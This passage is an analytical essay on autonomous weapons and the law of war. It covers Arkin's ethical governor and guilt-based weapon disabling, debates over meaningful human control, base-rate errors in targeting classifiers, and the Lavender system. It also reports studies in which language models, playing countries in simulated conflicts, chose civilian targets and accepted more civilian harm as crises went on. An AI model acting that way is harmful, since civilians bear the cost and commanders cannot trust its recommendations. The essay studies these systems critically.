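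The written answers would at least leave a record. If an officer's missions kept killing more civilians than he had predicted in his answers, his superiors could find out and question him. This would strengthen the rule of law, provided that someone investigated the results. The US military often failed to do this properly in Iraq and Syria.

WebGeneral also reverses the usual arrangement, because the machine gives permission and a person does the shooting. If soldiers may still refuse a mission that the program has authorised, the program works as a veto. If its approval counts as an order, soldiers may find it harder to object, because the software has supposedly already checked that the mission is lawful.

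### Two conceptions of law

MacIntosh raises the possibility that his own argument assumes a false picture of law. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally and without exception. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing debate. Its rules are inherently ambiguous, so people have to argue about what they mean and whether they fit each case.

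Parking enforcement fits the rote conception, and computers already check most people's tax returns. Some rules in the law of war are also close to rote, such as the ban on shooting a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. Others require deliberation, for example about whether civilian deaths would be "excessive".

MacIntosh thinks machines could manage the second kind too, and he imagines two machine judges to show how. One bases its sentences on remorse. A human interviewer rates the offender's remorse from one to ten, and the machine gives a light sentence for a high score and a heavier one for a medium score. MacIntosh suggests that people might come to find this method good enough, crude as it sounds, because law and morality leave a lot of latitude.

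The other machine judge picks at random from the interpretations that the two parties propose, then searches past cases for a valid argument for its choice. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. Someone unaware of the random choice might find the verdict plausible. MacIntosh concludes that a machine's verdicts could be adequate, since "good enough is all that law ever is".

He is right that law is coarse, at least in war, where experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are proportionate. Suppose reasonable commanders would accept limits anywhere from two to six civilian deaths for destroying an ammunition dump. If a machine's limit of four were a mistake, it would be one that a good commander might also make.

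How the machine chooses among the acceptable answers still matters. If it chose at random, it could approve one strike and reject another exactly like it, and the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike. The machine could avoid this by sticking to its first choice, as courts follow precedent, but its published reasons would still have had nothing to do with its decision. Haidt thinks people also justify their moral judgements afterwards, and MacIntosh says much the same of human judges. But a judge's first impression at least depends on the case, unlike a random choice. The choice also affects the people near the ammunition dump, since a limit of two would protect some whom a limit of six would not.

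MacIntosh goes further, suggesting that we may learn how detailed our law is by seeing what we could make a machine follow. This risks lowering the standard to whatever machines can meet. Suppose a weapon recognises a soldier as out of the fight only if he raises his hands. A soldier with two broken arms cannot do that, yet the law protects him because he is wounded. The weapon's failure to recognise him would not show that the law is less detailed than we thought.

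MacIntosh's suggestion has some merit, because trying to write down a rule can reveal that one of its distinctions serves no purpose. He compares this to teaching our morality to people from another culture, which can make us rethink what it is reasonable to demand. A fair test would be to ask people which distinctions matter before telling them which ones a machine can make.

The rule-of-law argument for machines is strongest for rules that can be applied by rote, where people agree on what the law requires but fail to do it. Where the law requires deliberation, a machine can apply a limit consistently, but someone still has to choose and defend that limit.

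### Knowing when to break the law

MacIntosh also concedes that understanding law, even when it consists of rote rules, partly means "knowing that sometimes you should break it", and he doubts that another law always permits the breach. Blind obedience would therefore be a failure of the whole project of automating law.

A machine that always obeys will carry out a wicked law. Designers could let it disobey on moral grounds, but that would make it less predictable, and predictability was much of its appeal. The problem is smaller in war, because soldiers may spare a lawful target without breaking the law. Designers could limit that disobedience to holding fire. This would offer limited protection against a murderous government, which could usually order engineers to change the software.

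MacIntosh explains what full moral judgement would take by drawing on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. On MacIntosh's reading, people have ends, or goals that matter to them, and they jointly make the rules that let everyone pursue their ends. A full moral agent would have to make choices because they are right, justify them to others, learn from its moral mistakes and have ends of its own.

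MacIntosh first suggests that a machine without feelings might manage this if it became less likely to pursue a goal the more that goal interfered with other people's. But nobody, including the machine, would care whether it achieved its goals, so nobody would have to make way for it. He says it might be fit to rule people but not to vote with them, because a vote expresses what the voter wants. In the end he doubts that it could be a full moral agent, concluding that "a fully moral and legal agent must care".

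Machines that cared might have a right to vote and a claim on resources, and factories could build them in huge numbers. MacIntosh admits that these difficulties might cancel out his original reason for wanting impartial machines. A weapon that cared might also be concerned for its own survival, a concern Arkin was glad to leave out.

This part of the article fits badly with MacIntosh's case for the weapons that armies are likely to build. He says people should let a device choose its own behaviour only if it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the situations it is meant for, and that only a full moral agent can do this. No existing weapon is close to being one. His argument about dividing up the work can still succeed if weapons do a narrow job within limits that people set. People would then also remain accountable, since he would hold a device responsible only if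 it could choose its own ends.

### Launching without reconsidering

People can be accountable for a weapon without watching it until it strikes. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a person should decide close to the moment of killing, because that is the last chance to reconsider. In his 2021 article, MacIntosh compares this chance to the final phone call to a governor who might stop an execution, but he argues that it is sometimes better not to reconsider.

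A commander may see the situation most clearly at launch and expect only confusion or temptation later. A threat may deter an enemy only if nobody can call it off. The radio link needed to recall a weapon can also let hackers in. And some weapons, such as bullets, cannot be recalled once fired.

MacIntosh assumes a commander with morally good aims who has weighed the likely results of an attack. He argues that she should resist compassion if she knew beforehand that it would tempt her to call off the attack, but should reconsider if she learns new facts, such as that many more people will die than she predicted. He also allows for actions that might teach a person something morally new, a possibility he takes from Martha Nussbaum's work on mercy.

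The value of being able to recall a weapon therefore depends on how often the facts change. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 launches, civilians enter the area after the launch. An operator who can recall the weapon spots the civilians and calls off the attack in 7 of those 10 cases, which leaves 3 wrongful attacks. But the operator also gets nervous and wrongly calls off 9 of the other 90 attacks, some of which the army could repeat. Most people would probably accept that. If civilians arrived after only 1 launch in 100, an operator with the same error rates would prevent fewer than one wrongful attack and call off about ten proper ones.

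MacIntosh would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He says we would choose a good robot that would kill only people who deserved it over a bad person who would kill someone innocent. Almost anyone would, if they knew which was which. But moral control is a result, and an army also needs a procedure for achieving it. Inspectors can check whether an operator had enough time, good information and a way to abort the attack. People would have to examine the decision themselves to find out whether an attack was morally right, so his standard also requires human judgement.

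### Human control or certification?

Human control is also hard to assess, because people disagree about what it means. According to Miracchi's *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) report that it was a major theme of UN talks by May 2014. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* describes how early advocates used the phrase both for a set of processes and as a test for prohibiting weapons.

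Heller takes his definition of meaningful human control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. It requires a person to be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have enough time to deliberate about the target and be able to abort the attack quickly. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which machines make no moral decisions.

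Looser versions of meaningful human control allow people to exercise it beforehand. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an expert archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, and so has meaningful control over the shot even though nobody can call back the arrow. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports that the United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", because "control" may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini defend "meaningful human control" as the right approach to the problem, though not a finished solution. They think governments are more likely to agree on how much control weapons need than on a definition of autonomy.

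Heller objects that the person in control must decide during the battle, with many of the same weaknesses as a soldier. Better technology may worsen the problem, because people check a machine less carefully the more reliable it has proved. He would move the human decisions to "the cooler moments before combat begins", when people can use slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking instead of the fast Type 1 thinking that combat demands. They would also be less tired, less angry and further from the noise and heat of battle.

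Time to think helps, but people can also use it to build a case for what they already want to do. The people who misread events in Kabul were in no danger, and the Hawija planners spent hours on their false estimate. Heller claims only that people who decide beforehand are less likely to make mistakes, which is plausible. But a mistake in a weapon's rules can affect every attack it makes, so the people who set those rules need to be much more careful than a soldier who fires one shot.

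Heller takes his alternative, meaningful human certification, from M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. She proposed it in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), where she used two military disasters to explain when people should have control and when machines should.

In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know. The pilots had to identify moving aircraft under time pressure. In 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a nearby warehouse, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied coordinates based partly on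 faulty maps. Teams usually plan attacks on fixed targets days or weeks ahead, but the review of this one failed to catch the mistake.

Cummings concludes that human control is most meaningful when people decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposes that a senior decision-maker certify that the target is lawful, and that the weapon's makers and buyers prove that it can identify and attack that target better than a person would in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

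The embassy bombing shows that the first layer can fail even when people have plenty of time. Cummings accepts this but points out that it is clear who is accountable. That would be an advantage under the rule of law, but only if someone holds those people to account.

Heller cites Cummings to support certification over control, but her own position was more cautious. She thought cruise missiles already outperformed pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. Against moving targets, she wanted people to stay in control for the time being, because computer vision was so unreliable. She wrote that if machines ever proved better than people at this, armies would be obliged to use them.

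Computer vision has improved greatly since 2019, but testing remains difficult. Cummings warned that engineers did not know how to predict when such systems would make a mistake. Even in the simplest case, an army that wanted to be 95% confident that a weapon wrongly attacked fewer than 1% of the civilians it met would need about 300 test encounters without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. The result would apply only to battles that resembled the tests. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes extending certification to other technology, such as self-driving cars, and calls for practical standards, which armies would also need.

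Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a third option. They report that the UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but they think any requirement of meaningful human control assumes that machines need close supervision. They would instead command machines in a way similar to mission command, which many Western armies follow. Under mission command, a commander sets out the aim and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve the aim. An earlier work with a similar title, *Meaningful human command* (2023), suggests drawing up "advance control directives" before deployment, so that people remain responsible for what the weapon does.

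Command is like certification in that people make the main decisions beforehand. But a commander trusts a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant understands what an order is for and can tell when following it would defeat its purpose. MacIntosh says a machine would need a similar ability to know when to break the law.

### Facts that only the battlefield supplies

People who decide in advance cannot know everything that will matter when the weapon strikes. They may certify an empty barracks as a target, and refugees may move in that night. Heller acknowledges that ordinary weapons have this problem too, since a cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to arrive and civilians may enter the area in the meantime.

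Advocates can reply that designers need not know the facts in advance if the weapon can detect them. For example, designers might program it to abort if its sensors detect an unarmed person within 50 metres of the target. MacIntosh wants machines that detect morally important changes and adjust to them, and he thinks their speed and stamina may make them better at this than people. Cummings also expects a certified weapon to adapt to changing conditions. The soldiers who activate it can use local knowledge to restrict where and when it may attack.

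This reply works when someone foresaw that a fact would matter and a sensor can detect it, but many important facts don't meet both conditions. In Kunar, the figures on the ridge were girls cutting grass with sickles, and a programmer might never have thought of sickles. The soldiers misread the scene too, but a person who looked again could have understood it without a rule about cutting grass.

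Heller discusses a similar example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He concedes that a person would be better than a machine at recognising that the children are playing if the guns look real and nothing the mother shouts reveals it. He adds that a terrified and exhausted soldier might well shoot anyway. On his account, a calm person would do better than the machine, which is a reason to have someone in a safe place watch and be able to stop the attack whenever there is time.

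For cases where there is no time, designers can program the weapon to hold its fire in any situation they did not plan for. But this works only if the weapon can detect that the situation is unfamiliar. If its software classifies a sickle as a rifle with high confidence, an instruction to wait when in doubt will not help.

The longer a weapon operates, the more the facts can change. MacIntosh says the trouble with landmines is that armies laid them with no plan for deactivating them when the war ended. Facts can also change within hours. An officer who certifies a weapon for an empty road at noon may not know who will be walking there at dusk. Certification should therefore expire before the facts it relies on are likely to change, which might mean months for an area of deep sea but only minutes for a street outside a school.

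## Can the law of targeting be written as an algorithm?

A weapon that people certify beforehand needs rules that a computer can apply. Arkin's group spent three years trying to write some for the US Army. In the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), he calls the result an artificial "conscience". Its main part is the ethical governor, which can veto a robot's attacks.

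### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapons that carry it out. Arkin named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. In the group's demonstrations, the rest of the robot's software tried to attack every enemy it recognised, and the governor had to stop the attacks that were wrong.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, divide the rules into prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and require the robot to attack certain targets, such as enemy convoys. Each rule has a description for people to read and a logical formula for the computer. For example, under the formula that protects cultural property, the governor blocks an attack if the robot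 has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

Other software turns sensor readings and reports into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". The governor then allows a shot only if all of these conditions hold:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
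3. No prohibition applies. (If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.)
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. Some combination of weapon and firing position can destroy the target without too much harm to civilians.

If a prohibition blocks the shot, the governor reports which one, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

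The fourth condition is stricter than the law. Arkin wanted a robot to fire only when its orders demanded it, partly so that someone would be clearly responsible for each order. But once all five conditions hold, the robot must fire, whereas a soldier could still decide not to.

The group modelled one demonstration on the US military's 2006 decision not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. A simulated drone found enemy soldiers in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

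The rule is described as forbidding attacks on cultural property, but its formula forbids attacks on anyone near such property. The formula would protect a mortar crew firing from beside a museum, even if the drone could hit the crew without touching the building. A programmer also has to decide how many metres count as "near". This mistake makes the drone more cautious, but another mistranslation could make it less cautious.

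### How much harm is too much?

To meet the fifth condition, the software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It looks for firing positions that break no prohibition and picks the one that would do the least harm. If that is still too much for a target of this importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon will do, it holds fire. The prototype used the following limits, which the group invented for the demonstration:

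| Importance of the target | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

People make the moral decisions here when they rate the target and define "low" and "high", and the software only looks up the answer. For a target rated 5, it allows even the highest category of harm, so no attack on such a target could count as disproportionate, although the law exempts no target from the proportionality rule.

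The search also stops too early. Suppose a bomb would cause medium harm, a slightly less effective missile would cause none, and the target is rated 3. Under the group's procedure, the software would accept the bomb without evaluating the missile. Yet Arkin and his colleagues say the governor should minimize civilian harm, and the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to choose their weapons with that aim. A programmer who noticed the problem could correct it in a few lines.

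In another demonstration, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital and an apartment block, with a taxi parked nearby. The governor rejected every position from which a bomb would damage either building. It then found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. A human planner might have waited for the convoy to drive on, but the software could not choose to wait because it compared weapons and positions, not times.

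### Human overrides

People can overrule the governor, but stopping an attack is much easier than starting one. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a design in which one operator can make the robot hold its fire immediately. Making it fire against the governor's decision takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior, who must first read and acknowledge each rule they are about to break. The system records the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he hoped this kind of review would discourage illegal attacks. The group also suggested leaving out the power to override a prohibition, so that the system could err only by not firing.

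The override reverses whatever the governor has decided, which could be dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator reverses that decision, so the robot holds its fire. An ambulance then arrives, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the operator's reversal is still in effect, it becomes an order to fire. The two-person requirement should prevent this, but only if the software reapplies it whenever the governor's decision changes.

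When an operator controls the weapon directly, the system can also check the operator's decision by displaying the rules that a shot would break and requiring a second pull of the trigger. The argument from emotion supports this kind of use best.

There is little evidence that any of this works. The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for simulating robot missions. To test the system that briefs operators on their duties, an experimenter posed as a new user on two missions, one of them based on footage of a helicopter pilot being ordered to kill a wounded man. The system displayed the relevant rules, but the group did not yet know whether people who saw them would obey the law more often.

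The group also assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately, though it said the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. The demonstrations therefore show only what the logic does when its information is correct. Arkin listed target identification among the "daunting problems" that remained in 2010, along with putting treaties into a form that machines can use.

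### Simulated guilt

The governor acts before the robot fires, so Arkin's group added an "ethical adaptor" to respond afterwards if an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. The adaptor keeps a score called "guilt" and switches off weapons as the score rises, starting with the most destructive.

After each attack, the robot estimates the damage and adds to its score:

guilt = a × (N + 50E + 25B)

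N is the number of civilian casualties. E measures how far those casualties exceeded the number allowed for a target of that importance, and B is the same measure for damage to buildings. The factor a is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Any casualty on the robot's own side counts as infinite guilt.

In the main demonstration, a simulated helicopter on a mission of medium importance dropped a bomb that was predicted to harm no civilians. Troops nearby reported two dead civilians and a badly damaged building. The software rated the excess civilian harm and the excess building damage as 1 each, so the score was 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, and the helicopter lost the use of its bombs. It attacked the next target with a missile, again harmed more civilians than predicted, and reached the maximum score of 100. That switched off all its weapons, though it could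 still fly reconnaissance. The score cannot fall during a mission, and only an operator's override or a review afterwards can restore the weapons.

Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the example shows how easily partiality can enter a program. One casualty on the robot's own side disarms it completely. When civilian casualties stay within the permitted limits, it takes 134 of them to disarm the robot completely on a mission of medium importance, and 200 on one of high importance. Disarming a robot that has hit its own troops is sensible because something has clearly gone wrong, but 134 civilian casualties should raise the same suspicion.

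The adaptor seems an odd invention for Arkin, who lists the absence of emotion among a robot's advantages. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he says he firmly believes that moral emotions are a component of moral behaviour. By 2019 his group was proposing that a robot's simulated emotions determine which ethical theory should guide it in a given situation.

These views are consistent if the aim is to remove some emotions and imitate others. In a survey that Arkin's group ran for the Army project, 59% of respondents thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot and 49% thought the same of guilt, while 75% opposed anger. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with higher education and a positive attitude to robots, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion.

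The adaptor's design is based on the idea that guilt serves a useful function, but not that a machine must feel guilt to perform it. The group says explicitly that its robot would feel nothing. The robot would behave exactly the same if programmers renamed the score "fault count".

But the score does only part of what guilt does for people. A soldier can imagine how he would feel about killing a child and hold his fire, whereas the adaptor responds only after someone has been hurt and someone else has counted the casualties. Troops in the demonstration were close enough to count them, but the US military often failed to count casualties properly after real air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The adaptor's response may also be the wrong one, since giving a smaller weapon to a robot that has mistaken farmers for fighters does not correct the mistake.

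### Good rules, bad information

A robot can apply a sound rule perfectly and still attack mostly civilians. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and a classifier labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It would flag 19 fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28% of the people it flags (19 of 68) would be fighters.

The same classifier does much better where fighters are more common:

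| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

An army could therefore test the weapon on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, find that 95% of those it flagged were soldiers, and then send it to a town where most of those it flags are civilians. For 95% of those flagged in that town to be soldiers, the classifier would have to flag only one civilian instead of 49.

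Arkin's requirement of a minimum certainty helps only if the software accounts for how rare fighters are. Suppose it reports 95% certainty because that was its accuracy in tests, and the governor requires 90%. All 49 civilians misidentified as fighters would then meet the requirement.

If the robot also needed a second classifier of the same quality to agree, and the two made independent errors, it would flag about 18 fighters and only two or three civilians. But if engineers trained both on the same pictures, both might make the same mistakes, such as taking a sickle for a rifle.

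This arithmetic is a reason to judge a targeting algorithm by whom it would attack in a particular place, as well as by how closely its rules match the law. It is not a reason to prefer soldiers, because they face the same arithmetic, and the attack in Kabul suggests that they handle it badly too.

### Why legal rules are hard to code

Even with perfect information, someone would have to translate the law into code. That is possible only if the law is codifiable, meaning that rules can express it so fully that applying them takes no further judgement. Arkin's group thought fairly simple logic would be enough, because the law of war states what it requires and forbids "relatively clearly". Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point is less confident in *LAWS and the Law* (2024). He sees the prospect of reducing avoidable harm as the best moral reason to adopt autonomous weapons,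 but he thinks it is hard to build a machine that follows the law, for three reasons.

One difficulty is that legal rules vary, both in whether they forbid, require or permit an act and in how specific they are. An instruction to a computer is completely specific, while a principle such as treating people with respect is so general that people have to interpret it each time. Laws range between these extremes. The governor's formulas suit specific rules, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone. They suit the duty of "constant care" to spare civilians much less well, because that duty covers a whole operation, from the choice of route to the hour of the attack, not just the moment before a shot.

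The shifting meaning of words is another difficulty. The First Additional Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians from attacks at sea or in the air. How strict this rule is depends on what counts as reasonable, and communities differ about that. Schieman has the same problem when he tells his son not to hit people. He means something like "unless they are physically harming you", but he struggles to list all the exceptions. A programmer can define "near" by choosing a distance, but defining "reasonable" in the same way would replace the law's standard with the programmer's.

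The last difficulty Schieman raises is that people have to apply the rules together. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. But in fighting insurgents, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seem to be helping the wounded, because insurgents also use such vehicles to recover weapons. A programmer could code both rules. Yet a man driving his bleeding brother to hospital in the family car is doing what the Convention is meant to protect. A governor would check for a red cross, find none and move on to the next rule, whereas a person might consider what both rules are for before deciding about this car.

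Advocates can reply that a weapon only needs to behave lawfully, whether or not it represents the law internally. A neural network, which learns from examples instead of written rules, might do so after training on thousands of lawful decisions. Schieman has some sympathy with this reply, but he worries that the network would learn only something close to the ban on attacking civilians, such as sparing them unless the target is very important, and that nobody could detect the difference by inspecting the network. He also doubted that such systems could handle cases unlike their training data. That doubt is weaker now because newer models are much better at unfamiliar problems, but people still cannot determine the exact rule that a network has learned by examining it.

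Arkin's group avoided the problem by keeping neural networks out of the governor, so that people could inspect and correct every rule. But a modern weapon would probably use a neural network to recognise people and vehicles. People could then inspect the rule but not the reason the robot took someone for a fighter.

### Judgement that no list can contain

Some philosophers think the obstacle goes beyond the wording of treaties. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning that no list of rules would let someone without moral understanding reach the right answer in every situation. In their view, good judgement also takes abilities such as moral imagination, seeing that a fact matters morally, or adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together.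 They argue that a robot cannot have these abilities even in principle and therefore cannot reproduce human moral judgement.

This argument concerns morality, and the law of war is narrower. States wrote that law for armies of ordinary recruits, so the parts that require only rote application can be clear even if no rule could settle what the sniper should do about the boy carrying ammunition. The philosophers' argument applies mainly to the parts that require deliberation.

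Their claim about what is possible in principle is also more convincing against a machine that works through a list, as the governor does, than against one that learns from examples. Researchers can at least test whether a learning machine's decisions match those of thoughtful people. Purves and his colleagues would still object that the machine does not act for the right reasons, but that is different from objecting that it will decide badly.

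An incomplete list of rules can be useful for vetoing attacks but dangerous for selecting targets. A veto needs only conditions that are enough to make an attack wrong, such as "the target has raised both hands". If the list has gaps, some unlawful attacks will go ahead, but they would have gone ahead without the list too. A weapon that selects its own targets needs conditions that are enough to make an attack right. "He is carrying a rifle" is not enough, because he may be a police officer, a shepherd guarding his flock or a soldier on his way to surrender. The programmer has to foresee every exception, and each one missed may lead to an innocent person's death. The argument from codifiability is therefore much stronger against letting coded rules select people to kill than against letting them stop an attack.

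Heller argues that much of distinction is object recognition, which computers are getting better at. This is convincing for tanks, warships and raised hands, but less so for people without uniforms, whose status may depend on what they are doing and why. A man carrying a crate towards the front may lose his protection if it holds ammunition but not if it holds bread, and a camera may not show which it holds. Such cases are common. Of the 136 conflicts since 1945 that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose for *WARBENCH* to reflect modern warfare, 77% were civil wars or insurgencies and only 14% were wars between states.

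### Weighing lives against military advantage

Proportionality is harder still, because it compares two things with no common unit. Planners can estimate that an attack will kill four civilians and delay an enemy column by six hours, but they have no formula for working out how many hours of delay are worth one life.

Part of the task needs no such formula. If two attacks would destroy the same bridge at the same risk to the attackers, the one that would kill fewer civilians is plainly better. Software can compare thousands of weapons, angles and times this way, faster than any planner. Lawyers treat this comparison as part of the separate duty to take precautions. It does not settle whether even the least harmful attack is worth making.

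Heller rightly replies that people have no common measure for proportionality either, and the wide disagreement among experts supports him. Critics therefore cannot fault a machine for lacking one. But a fixed limit may still be worse than a commander's judgement, because the military value of a target changes. A bridge may matter greatly while an enemy column is approaching it and hardly at all a day later, once the column has surrendered. A table like the one in Arkin's prototype depends on someone keeping the bridge's rating up to date. If nobody does, the software will go on allowing civilian deaths for an advantage that no longer exists.

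### Can language models apply the law?

Large language models could overcome some of these difficulties. They learn from vast amounts of text how people use words such as "reasonable", and they can process several rules at once. The US military is already buying them to help with planning. Two recent studies tested how well the output of such models complies with the law of war.

Li and colleagues gave nine models tactical problems based on the 136 conflicts, with names and places removed. The problems included dilemmas about human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Experts in military law had checked what the law required in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, gave lawful recommendations 92.0% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model from Meta, did so 31.0% of the time.

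An accuracy of 92% is low for a weapon that acts alone, even though an officer might do worse. If a mission raised five legal questions and the model's errors were independent, the model would get all five right about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). On questions of proportionality, the score may measure agreement with the experts who checked the answers as much as it measures accuracy, since other experts might have disagreed.

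The gap between the two models matters because a small drone may not be able to carry the hardware for a large one, and an enemy can jam its link to a distant computer. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed models to run on weaker hardware, or removed information to imitate the confusion of battle. The models' recommendations broke the law less often when the models wrote out their reasoning first. This favours using them for plans that staff have hours to review, because a weapon may have no time for long reasoning.

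Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, play countries in 90 simulated conflicts and choose what to attack over several turns. All three attacked some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An army choosing between these two models would also be choosing how much danger to put civilians in, perhaps without knowing it.

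The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, with the average score for the civilian casualties expected from their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. Models do not experience exhaustion or grief, so escalation does not require the pressures that advocates blame for soldiers' misconduct. The models may have picked up the pattern from human writing about war, or the simulated crises may have become more serious, so that larger attacks brought larger advantages. Drinkall does not claim that there was a correct response to each crisis, so the rising score does not prove that the later strikes were disproportionate.

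The two studies are hard to compare because they used different tasks and different models. A model may recognise a human shield when asked about one, yet overlook the rule on human shields while pursuing a goal over many turns. The better results in the later study may also simply reflect better models. Developers have since released much stronger models, which could do better on both tests.

Li and colleagues also measured separately whether a model named the relevant legal rule and whether it obeyed that rule. This is close to Schieman's distinction between following a rule and merely complying with it. When a model writes "this is a hospital, so the attack is unlawful", a reviewer can check the stated reason, much as they can check the governor's report of which prohibition blocked a shot. But the governor reports the rule that actually stopped the shot, whereas a model might make up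 its explanation afterwards, like the people Haidt studied.

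## Are real targeting systems transparent and impartial?

Arkin's governor reported which rule each blocked shot would have broken, but his group tested it only in simulations. Armies have since used other software to choose real targets, so we can compare practice with the advocates' ideal of rules that anyone can read and that treat everyone alike. A system can meet one of these demands without the other. An army could publish a rule that counts a foreign civilian as a tenth of one of its own, or it could keep an even-handed rule secret.

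### What an outsider could inspect

Some targeting software consists of written rules, such as "do not fire within 200 metres of a hospital". An inspector can read the rule, object to the 200-metre limit and work out by hand what the program will do in a given case.

A learned classifier is harder to inspect. Engineers collect thousands of examples, label each one ("tank" or "not a tank") and have a computer adjust millions of numbers until its answers match the labels. An inspector could print out every number, but none of them means "gun barrel" or "tractor". The inspector would learn more from the list of categories, the labelled examples and the threshold, the score at which the system marks something as a target.

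A language model also consists of learned numbers, but it looks transparent because its instructions and answers are in ordinary language and anyone can read its stated reasons. Those reasons may not have produced the answer, and a small change in the question can change the answer.

| Software | What an outsider could read | What only testing can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Every rule and every number in it | Whether the facts the program receives are right |
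| Learned classifier | Target categories, labelled examples, threshold | Whom it gets wrong, and how often |
| Language model | Instructions, answers, stated reasons | Whether rewording the question changes the answer |

Outsiders can read an army's targeting rules only if the army lets them, and armies have a reason to refuse. An enemy who knows that an attacker will accept up to 20 civilian deaths can keep 21 civilians nearby to deter an attack. Complete openness could therefore put civilians in danger. An army could reduce this risk by publishing only its general rules and showing the details to independent inspectors in confidence.

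### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) gives the fullest public account of a targeting system in use. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call released the investigation on 3 April 2024. It relied on intelligence officers who had used the system in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

The army designed Lavender to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people, according to *‘Lavender’*. The officers said the system used machine learning to score almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The Conversation describes two companion systems. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the army when someone Lavender had marked went home,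 often to his family.

The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking member of Hamas, and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander. The army did not require them to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one officer who said staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

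The Israeli army rejected this account. It told the Guardian that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it used no artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It also said analysts had to verify each target independently.

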